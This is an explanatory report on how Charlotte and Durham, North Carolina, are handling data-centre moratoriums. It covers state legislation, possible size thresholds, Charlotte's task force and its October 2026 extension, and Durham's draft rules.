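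Charlotte and Durham do not control electricity rates. On July 23, Duke joined a federal pledge that households and small businesses would not pay for the growing electricity costs of data centers. Governor Josh Stein and Attorney General Jeff Jackson wanted the company to make that promise enforceable (McLaughlin, 2026, *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally binding*). They had good reason, because a voluntary pledge gives customers little recourse if their bills rise. A bill in Congress to press state regulators on the same issue stalled again in September (Roll Call, 2026, *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again*).

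State regulators can limit exhaust from backup generators, while a city can regulate their noise and, for new projects, their distance from homes. A council that wanted a complete ban on diesel backup could more easily obtain it as a condition of a rezoning than impose it on land where data centers are already allowed.

### What happened to the state bills?

By June 1, Charlotte's staff had counted at least nine state bills related to data centers. Senate Bill 730 got the furthest. A House committee added the data center provisions in May 2026, when it rewrote the bill, which was from the previous year. "We're being proactive to protect the ratepayers," said Representative Dean Arp, a Union County Republican who helped write the provisions, in WHQR's *NC bill proposes data center regulations* (2026).

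The North Carolina General Assembly's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2025), the bill's formal title, covers data centers with a peak monthly demand of at least 100 MW. In the version the House passed, it would:

- require developers to assess noise at homes and schools within 500 feet, and let local governments also ask about water, air quality, heat and nearby land;
- ban evaporation as a primary method of cooling;
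- require contracts that protect other customers from the cost of serving the data center, including minimum bills and terms for early termination;
- prohibit local governments from offering incentives to data centers or taking land for them.

Developers would have to complete the noise assessment before getting a building permit, even if they didn't need a rezoning. That would give Charlotte information it cannot now demand about large by-right projects. But the city would use the assessment to check compliance with its existing rules, so it still could not refuse a project that met them. The bill would not change local zoning powers or the limits on down-zoning.

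It would also have little effect on the four projects on Charlotte's June list. American Tower's project and Digital Uptown are far below 100 MW. The two hyperscale campuses have already been rezoned, although their developers might need assessments for buildings that don't yet have permits.

Cyndie Roberson of the National Coalition Against Cryptomining, who left North Carolina to escape nearby cryptocurrency mines and data centers, called the bill "so good", according to Inside Climate News' *A New N.C. Ratepayer Bill Puts the Brakes on Data Centers*. Kara Bunder of the Data Center Coalition objected to the cooling mandate, the contract requirements and the ban on local incentives, which the industry thought could make it harder for the state to attract data centers. WFAE's *NC House advances bill addressing data center development, mandating new nuclear plant* (2026) reported that manufacturers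 were also concerned about a requirement for contracts of at least 15 years.

The House-passed text requires a contract long enough for the utility to recover its added costs, rather than a fixed 15-year term. This fits the risk better because a data center that needs a new power plant should commit for longer than one that needs only a short power line. The objection to the cooling rule also has some merit, since a ban on evaporative cooling would apply even where a utility had plenty of treated wastewater to spare, and dry cooling would usually need more electricity.

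*Stringent data center bill clears North Carolina state House* (Skibell, 2026) reports that the House passed the bill 69–44 on June 3, with two Democrats joining the Republicans. E&E News' *North Carolina Legislature tests governor with data center bill* reported that the data center provisions resembled ideas Stein had asked his energy task force to consider. More divisive provisions would bar regulators from letting Duke retire large coal or gas plants until they had approved a new nuclear plant of at least 1,000 MW, and would have the state study whether to change its 2050 carbon-neutrality goal.

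The bill then stalled in the Senate Rules Committee. The Paper, a local news outlet, reported that a session after the November election might be the last chance to pass it this term. No Senate vote is known as of early December. Senators would also have to change at least one date, because the House version's deadline for environmental regulators to write the water rules, September 1, 2026, has passed.

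**A statewide moratorium.** House Bill 1189 would have stopped state and local permits for data centers of 100 MW or more from August 1, 2026, to August 1, 2028 (UNC School of Government, *H1189 Datacenter Transparency Act*, 2026). A pause on those terms would not have covered American Tower's project. The bill's last listed action was a referral to the House Rules Committee on May 5 (UNC School of Government, *Datacenter Transparency Act*, 2026). In October, environmental and political groups were still calling for a two-year pause on hyperscale data centers (Moody, *Environmental, political advocates call for data center moratorium in NC*, 2026).

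Two 2025 bills in the North Carolina General Assembly, House Bill 24 and Senate Bill 419, both titled *Restore Down-Zoning Authority*, would repeal the state's ban on down-zoning. Neither has passed. A narrower 2025 bill, *Down-Zoning/Person & Durham Cos*, would restore down-zoning authority only in Durham and Person counties and the cities of Durham and Roxboro. That would help Durham but leave Charlotte, which probably needs the change more, under the ban.

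**Limits on local moratoriums.** No known bill would take away local governments' power to impose moratoriums, though some legislators dislike how they have used it. Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* quoted an April opinion piece in which Republican representatives David Willis and Jeff McNeely wrote, "If we don't build this infrastructure here, it gets built somewhere else." McNeely is a primary sponsor of House Bill 24. His support for the bill is compatible with the opinion piece, because a council that could change its zoning more freely would have less need for a moratorium.

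Legislators did make progress on taxes. Stein wanted to end all of the state's tax breaks for data centers, which the Data Center Coalition said would signal that North Carolina was "closed for business" (Skibell, 2026, *Data centers push back on North Carolina's tax plan*). In July, House and Senate leaders reached a budget deal that would reduce the breaks but not eliminate them (Skibell, 2026, *North Carolina budget deal would trim but not eliminate data center tax breaks*).

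When Charlotte's council extended its moratorium in October, members said they were waiting to see whether state legislators would change local zoning powers, regulate data centers directly or adopt a statewide pause, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026). Some also passed on complaints from labor unions that the moratorium was keeping union members from new work. The wait for state action could be long. Democrats won major victories in November amid anger over electricity bills, but they still need Republican votes to change state energy policy, according to Canary Media's *Can North Carolina Democrats make progress on affordable clean energy?*

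### What could a local standard look like?

The American Planning Association recommends that local governments start by defining data centers as a distinct use. They can then set different rules according to floor area, site area, energy demand or water demand. Charlotte has a definition but no size categories, and Durham needs both.

Standards from the coastal town of Shallotte show how strict a local rule might be. They would keep data centers out of residential districts and flood hazard areas, and at least 1,000 feet from land zoned for homes. It isn't clear whether the town has adopted them. Even a very small data center would need about 72 acres around it without residential zoning, the area of a circle with a 1,000-foot radius. American Tower's site would not meet the standards because it has houses next door. In a city as built up as Charlotte, the same rule could exclude data centers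 from most of the districts that now allow them, and the down-zoning law makes that kind of result risky.

Fairfax County, Virginia, does more to separate small projects from large ones. It allows data centers by right in some districts but requires special review above 40,000 square feet in commercial areas or 80,000 in industrial ones, according to the National League of Cities' *Data Centers Fact Sheet* (2025). American Tower's building, at no more than 40,000 square feet on commercial land, would narrowly avoid the review. Digital Uptown would need it in either kind of area. Charlotte could copy the thresholds, but requiring review where it now allows data centers by right would raise the same legal question as Moraveck's proposal.

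### Floor area, megawatts or water?

The choice of measure can change which projects a rule covers. The table applies three possible thresholds to the projects on Charlotte's June list: Durham County's, the one in Senate Bill 730, and a hypothetical limit on daily water use. The water figures for the first three projects use the national average rate for data centers, and the one for Powerhouse is the city's estimate.

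| Project | Over 100,000 sq. ft.? | At least 100 MW? | Over 200,000 gallons a day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Tower | No | No | No, about 6,800 |
| Digital Uptown | Yes | No | No, about 27,000 |
| Digital Moore's Chapel | Yes | Yes | Yes, about 910,000 |
| AREP Powerhouse | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to 1.2 million in summer |

**Floor area** is the easiest measure to check before and after construction, and it suits rules about a building's height, bulk and appearance. But it is a poor guide to power demand. At the densities on Charlotte's list, a 100 MW data center could occupy from 250,000 to almost 1.4 million square feet. Site area is even less reliable. Recent projects have averaged 0.5 to 1.5 acres per megawatt, according to the American Planning Association (2025), but American Tower's property has about 19 acres per megawatt and Moore's Chapel has 0.4. A rule based on acreage could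 treat the smallest project on the list as a large one.

**Megawatts** are a better guide to heat, backup generators and the effect on the power grid, but they are difficult to check. Senate Bill 730 uses peak monthly demand, which nobody can measure until the data center is running, so a city would have to rely on the developer's forecast when it issued a permit. House Bill 1189 uses the load a facility is designed for, which an engineer can estimate from the plans. A local government could combine the two by approving a design load and requiring annual reports from the owner, if it had the legal authority.

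A threshold of 100 MW is also high enough to miss many older hyperscale data centers, and a developer could stay under it by planning for 99 MW. But the Senate bill counts a campus or a group of interconnected facilities as one data center, so a developer could not avoid the rules just by dividing a project into smaller buildings. Durham County could use similar wording to close the gap that critics found in its floor-area limit.

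A limit on **water use** would most directly address the concerns about drought, and utilities already meter the water they sell. But water use can vary widely among data centers of the same size. At the rate of Meta's data center in Forest City, Moore's Chapel would use about 150,000 gallons a day and fall below the hypothetical limit, while still drawing 400 MW. That result would be fair for a rule about water but poor for one about noise or electricity. A limit on the yearly average could also miss heavy use in summer.

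A single threshold would regulate some projects too heavily and others too lightly. Electricity contracts could depend on megawatts, water service on peak-day use, and special review on floor area. Noise limits need no size threshold, because a given level of fan noise affects neighbors the same way whether it comes from a 3 MW building or a 300 MW campus.

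## What have the cities done with the time?

Neither Charlotte nor Durham had adopted new data center rules by early December 2026. Charlotte spent the first five months of its moratorium mostly on research and public consultation, then extended it because no rules were ready for a vote. Durham's planners are working from a regional model ordinance, but elected officials haven't decided how large a data center the rules should allow.

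### How closely did Charlotte follow its timetable?

Charlotte gave itself 75 days for research and 75 days to propose and adopt any changes. On August 5, the city described the last steps in more detail in *City Outlines Data Center Engagement Opportunities for Community* (2026). A community task force would make its recommendations, and the city would post a draft policy online. Residents could then comment on the draft at a public hearing before the council voted around November 5.

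| Step | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Research | June 8 to August 22 | Staff were still studying outside research in late September |
| Recommended actions for the council committee | Late summer | On September 8, the committee heard a request for more time |
| Task force | Up to seven meetings, August 14 to September 24 | Still working on its recommendations in late October |
| Resident survey | August 17 to September 30 | Announced August 25; open until October 2 |
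| Public sessions | Six, September 2 to 29 | The city held all six |
| Draft policy and a hearing on it | Before November 5 | No draft is known; the October 12 hearing was about an extension |
| Council vote on new rules | Near November 5 | The council extended the moratorium on October 26 |

The consultation went roughly as planned, but the rule writing did not. The schedule was tight from the start, because the task force was not due to meet until the 67th day of the pause and its last possible meeting was six weeks before the pause ended. In those six weeks, staff would have had to turn the recommendations into legal language, publish a draft and give notice of a hearing before the council could vote.

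City of Charlotte staff seem to have anticipated that new rules might not be ready before the moratorium ends. In their August 3 presentation, on day 56, they told the committee that the council would eventually consider either new rules or an extension.

### Who is on the task force?

The task force was the city's second citizens' group. The first, a focus group, met with technical experts on July 9 to discuss what was known about data centers and where the city needed more information. Its 19 listed members included environmental advocates, commercial developers, neighborhood leaders, two utility experts and Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition.

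That summer, council members complained that staff had started appointing people to a community group without consulting the council, and the city agreed to reassess its approach, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Charlotte City Council to reassess conversation around data centers*. The complaint was probably about the focus group. For the task force, staff let each council member choose one person and added others from advisory committees and business districts.

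Staff had planned for 20 members. The City of Charlotte's *Data Centers* (2026), an August 18 announcement, named 19:

- **District appointees:** Rob Keast (District 1), Ron Ross (2), Missy Eppes (3), Toni Mingo (4), Christopher John Scalise (5), Pasha Maher (6) and Tim Sittema (7)
- **At-large appointees:** Robert Dawkins, Kibri Everett, Janet Garner-Mullins and Shawn Grady
- **City advisory bodies:** Barbara Bleiweis (Charlotte Water Advisory Committee), Matt Langston (Ordinance Advisory Committee) and Douglas Welton (Planning Commission)
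- **Business districts:** Adam Rhew (SouthPark Community Partners), Michael Smith (Center City Partners) and Keith Stanley (University City Partners)
- **Research and environmental groups:** Robert Cox (UNC Charlotte) and Jeff Robbins (Clean AIRE NC)

Some of them had already taken positions on the moratorium. Dawkins's group, Action NC, rallied for it, while Welton thought it unwise to halt development whenever the council did not understand something. Mingo is almost certainly Antoinette Mingo, the University City resident who has criticized the Powerhouse campus and who told WSOC-TV in September that data centers "should not be in residential communities at all".

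Only Cox, Grady, Robbins and Ross had also been in the focus group. Diorio and the two utility experts were not on the new list, and no member was listed as a representative of a data center company, Duke Energy or a labor union. The city listed the 11 council appointees only by the council seat of the member who chose them, so some may work in those fields. Staff also planned to have technical experts answer questions at the meetings, which would help with engineering but wouldn't give construction workers a say in the recommendations.

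Staff divided data center policy into nine sections and promised the task force a "deep dive" into each. The seven planned meetings totaled 16.5 hours, which left less than two hours per section even if members spent no time debating their recommendations. Staff also scheduled the September 10 meeting on the same evening as one of the public sessions, so members could not have attended both in full.

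### What has it recommended?

The task force's main known recommendation is about timing. On September 8, it asked the council committee for more time to gather residents' views, study other cities' policies and coordinate with state agencies such as the Department of Environmental Quality, according to WSOC-TV's *Committee recommends longer pause on Charlotte data center approvals*. It also argued that all the new rules should take effect at the same time, because members thought adopting them piecemeal could lead to more moratoriums and leave businesses unsure what the city would require.

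Waiting for a complete package makes sense for zoning. Otherwise, a developer might design a building around new rules for cooling equipment, then have to redesign it a few months later because the city has changed the required distance from homes. The argument is less convincing for noise, because the city already has a noise ordinance that it could update separately. The Powerhouse campus, which the moratorium doesn't affect, is scheduled to open in 2027. If the city waits, the old noise limits could still apply when the first computers there start running.

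No final policy recommendations are known. On October 28, the City of Charlotte still expected the task force to review research, meet with policy experts and "consolidate" its recommendations during the extension.

### What did the city ask residents?

Charlotte held four public sessions in person and two on Zoom. The in-person sessions were at a park on Beatties Ford Road, a city water facility on West Tyvola Road, a community center on Central Avenue and a church in University City, according to the City of Charlotte's meeting schedule, *Data Centers* (2026). Residents could ask questions as well as comment, and the city compiled their feedback for the council.

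The last session was on September 29, three weeks after the committee endorsed an extension and a day after the council scheduled the hearing on it. Residents' comments at the later sessions came too late to affect the decision to seek more time, but they could still affect the eventual rules.

The city also ran an online survey, announced in late August in the City of Charlotte's *Data Centers* (2026). The city planned to have residents rank their concerns and pick solutions they might support. Anyone interested could respond, so the answers may help staff find problems they had missed, but they can't show what share of Charlotte residents holds a given view.

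### The outside report

In June, staff promised independent research by an environmental consultant. The World Resources Institute appears to have taken on at least part of that work. Its report covers the known impacts of data centers and what other local governments have done about them, with some assessment of environmental effects specific to Charlotte.

It's unclear when the city commissioned the report. The research was available by September 28, when staff said they needed more time to study it, and the city had put the report on its website by late October. The report doesn't directly recommend changes to Charlotte's rules, so the city still had to decide what to do about the impacts, with little time left before November 5.

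### The closest thing to a draft

Staff's August 3 presentation listed possible requirements for developers. The list is the best available guide to what Charlotte might propose, although it is not legal text.

| Subject | What staff thought the city could do | What staff were still evaluating |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Require a conservation plan | Ongoing reports of water use |
| Energy | Require a conservation plan | The requirements in Senate Bill 730 |
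| Noise | Require a mitigation plan; update the noise ordinance | Wording on low-frequency hum |
| Light | Require a lighting study | Stricter limits on stray light and color |
| Air quality | Require an impact assessment | Allowing fossil fuel systems only for emergencies and testing |
| Zoning | Require community meetings or notices | A new definition, with added requirements for "high-intensity" projects |
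| Closure | Require a decommissioning plan | |

Many of these ideas would require a developer to submit a plan or study with its application, which would give residents information they lacked about Powerhouse and Hood Road. But a conservation plan does not save much water unless the city sets a target or can reject a weak plan. Staff also warned that zoning reviewers would probably need outside help to judge the plans, and that the city would need to consider how to check compliance after a data center opened.

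By late September, staff wanted to do technical research on "capacity verification" and cooling standards, WSOC-TV reported. Capacity verification presumably means checking that a data center draws no more power than its developer stated, and the same problem led Durham County to use floor area. It is less clear why staff wanted to study cooling standards, because they had said in August that the building code prevented the city from requiring specific cooling systems. They may have been considering a limit on water use that would let developers choose their own equipment.

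### How did nine more months become 11?

On September 8, the council committee approved a staff request to seek up to nine more months. Deputy City Manager Alyson Craig said staff needed the time to work on air pollution monitoring and noise limits, according to WFAE. A nine-month extension from November 5 would have ended in early August 2027.

WFAE expected the full council to vote on September 14, but staff only gave an update that night. On September 28, the council scheduled a public hearing for October 12. By then the proposal had grown from nine months to up to 11. Published accounts don't explain the change. Air monitoring and noise limits were already among the reasons for the nine-month proposal.

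### The October 12 hearing

Residents at the hearing asked the council to extend the pause, while workers wanted it to end, Turner reported in *Ahead of data center vote, City Council hears from residents* (2026). WSOC-TV's *City Council plans to vote on whether to extend data center pause* (2026) explains each side's reasons more fully, using interviews from two weeks later.

Ulysses Agard lives very close to American Tower's property on Hood Road and chose the neighborhood because it was quiet. He wanted a longer pause because he worried about noise and the data center's demands on utilities, and the extension gives him at least a delay.

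Jessica Wilson, a union electrician, said data center construction had given her steady work and let her buy a house and pay off debt. Her assignments usually last 18 to 24 months. But she also said she didn't want to build anything that would hurt her child or her community.

The moratorium has not stopped work on the largest projects, because construction can continue at both hyperscale campuses. But an electrician whose assignments last two years at most needs another project to start as each one finishes, and a pause of about 16 months could leave a gap in work around the end of the decade. The size of any gap would depend on what developers would have built in Charlotte without the moratorium and on how much other construction work there is.

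### What did the 42 percent say?

On the day the council voted on the extension, WSOC-TV reported that 42% of North Carolina adults in a poll favored a temporary pause or opposed more data center development. SurveyUSA conducted the poll earlier that month for WSOC-TV and the Raleigh station WRAL. It was separate from Charlotte's online survey and does not show what Charlotte residents in particular thought.

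A nearly equal 43% wanted to encourage development or to allow it if companies paid the full cost of energy, water and infrastructure. The one-point gap is too small to show which side was ahead. The remaining 15% presumably weren't sure.

The combined figures also group people with different views. Someone who wants a pause until the city has better rules may agree more with someone who would make companies pay their full costs than with someone who wants no more data centers at all. Members of Charlotte's council could reasonably support both a pause and making companies pay their full costs.

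Opposition was higher when pollsters asked about people's own communities. In Elon University's summer *Elon Poll*, 53% of North Carolinians opposed locating data centers where they lived. That question is closer to the one Agard faces. Because the two polls asked different questions, they do not show that opinion changed between the summer and October.

### The October 26 extension

The council voted unanimously to extend the moratorium to no later than October 18, 2027. That added 347 days to the original 150, for a maximum of 497 days from June 8, 2026.

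Council members mainly said they needed more time to study how to regulate data centers and wanted to see what the state legislature would do. LaWana Mayfield still wanted to know how far data centers should be from existing and planned homes. Dante Anderson, who had voted against a hearing in April, called data centers "an economic opportunity".

Kimberly Owens said the council had no other option, according to Turner. In April she had doubted that a moratorium was a good idea. The council had no other option only if it wanted to finish all its rules before accepting any new applications. Otherwise, it could have narrowed the pause to large data centers, as Raleigh had done earlier that month, or updated the noise ordinance and let the rest of the pause expire.

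The work plan for the extension has four main parts:

- staff will consult more experts on how to regulate data centers;
- a consultant will draft detailed mitigation requirements and policy language;
- the task force will finish its recommendations;
- the city will coordinate with the other bodies that regulate data centers.

Public engagement will also continue, but as of October 28 the city had not set a timeline for it. The city's summary of the plan also gives no date for a draft. The original schedule was too optimistic, but residents could use it to see in September that the city was running late. Without similar dates for 2027, they would find it harder to judge whether the city will need another extension.

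### Did Charlotte meet the state's conditions for renewal?

State law allows a city to extend a moratorium only if it has taken "all reasonable and feasible steps" it originally proposed and new facts and conditions justify more time. In August, staff described the first condition to council members as "good-faith efforts", which sounds easier to meet because a city could try sincerely and still skip a step it could reasonably have taken.

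Charlotte's record on the first condition is fairly good. The city obtained outside research, consulted residents and formed a task force, which went beyond the June draft. Staff also set up a process for checking exemptions and have been tracking inquiries and attempted applications. A developer could point to the missing late-summer recommendations and the task force's late start, but a judge might accept that the city had good reason to consult more widely than it first planned.

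The new facts are harder to identify. The World Resources Institute report is the best candidate, particularly its findings about Charlotte, because the city did not have it in June. If the city relies on the report, it should be able to explain which findings made more time necessary. Records of attempted applications could also help if they show that developers of large projects are waiting for the pause to end.

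Waiting for the legislature is a weaker reason. The state House passed Senate Bill 730 on June 3, five days before Charlotte adopted its moratorium, and legislators had already introduced the bill for a statewide pause. Both bills could still affect Charlotte's rules, but neither was new. The council's case would be stronger if it relied on what the city had learned since June. The council would have to include those findings in the ordinance itself, regardless of what members said on the night of the vote.

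### Durham's question for developers

Durham's first practical change was to require applicants to disclose whether they will use the property as a data center. The new question is on the applications that planning staff can approve without a council vote.

This is a weak check, because an honest "yes" can stop a project during the city's moratorium. INDY Week reported that Sara Young, the planning director, acknowledged to the county commissioners on August 24 that applicants could "leave that conveniently out". The question also covers only what an applicant plans at the time, so it would not catch an owner who gets approval for a warehouse and converts it two years later.

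Young said any later enforcement against a conversion would depend "on what the regulations are", so Durham needs a rule that covers conversions as well as new buildings. Staff could also compare an applicant's answer with the electrical and cooling plans, since a data center needs far more power and cooling than an ordinary warehouse.

### When will Durham's rules be ready?

The joint planning department can prepare a single set of rules, but the council and the commissioners must each approve them. Both pauses end in May 2027 (Michaels and Chen, 2026, *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers*). No public date is known for a draft or its hearings.

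At the latest known discussion, on November 4, Durham's city and county leaders supported requiring public review for new data centers, according to *Durham Weighs Data Center Rules and Size Limits* (Platt, 2026). This would be a significant change, because staff have approved data centers as ordinary industrial buildings. Planners are drawing on a model ordinance from Central Pines Regional Council.

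The leaders did not settle on a maximum size. They wanted more research on smaller facilities and hospital systems, and on whether the limits should be different inside the city. Much the same questions divided the city and county in August. A hospital may need its own computers close by, but if the rules exempt every building that serves a hospital, they will need to define how much of a building's computing must be for the hospital. Separate limits for the city could let the county accommodate RTP, though residents who wanted the county to pause smaller data centers in September would probably object.

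From November 4, Durham had about six months to write and adopt its rules. It can act quickly when officials agree, and in June it changed its moratorium rules in under three weeks. But that was a short procedural amendment, and data center rules will need definitions, size limits and standards that both governments accept.

Durham is not known to have appointed a task force or run a survey like Charlotte's. Residents have mostly made their case at public meetings. After the tense August hearing, Scott Levitan of the Research Triangle Foundation told INDY Week that he hoped the two sides could "sit around a table" and agree on reasonable expectations. If officials want to hold those talks before they publish a draft, they will have to start soon.
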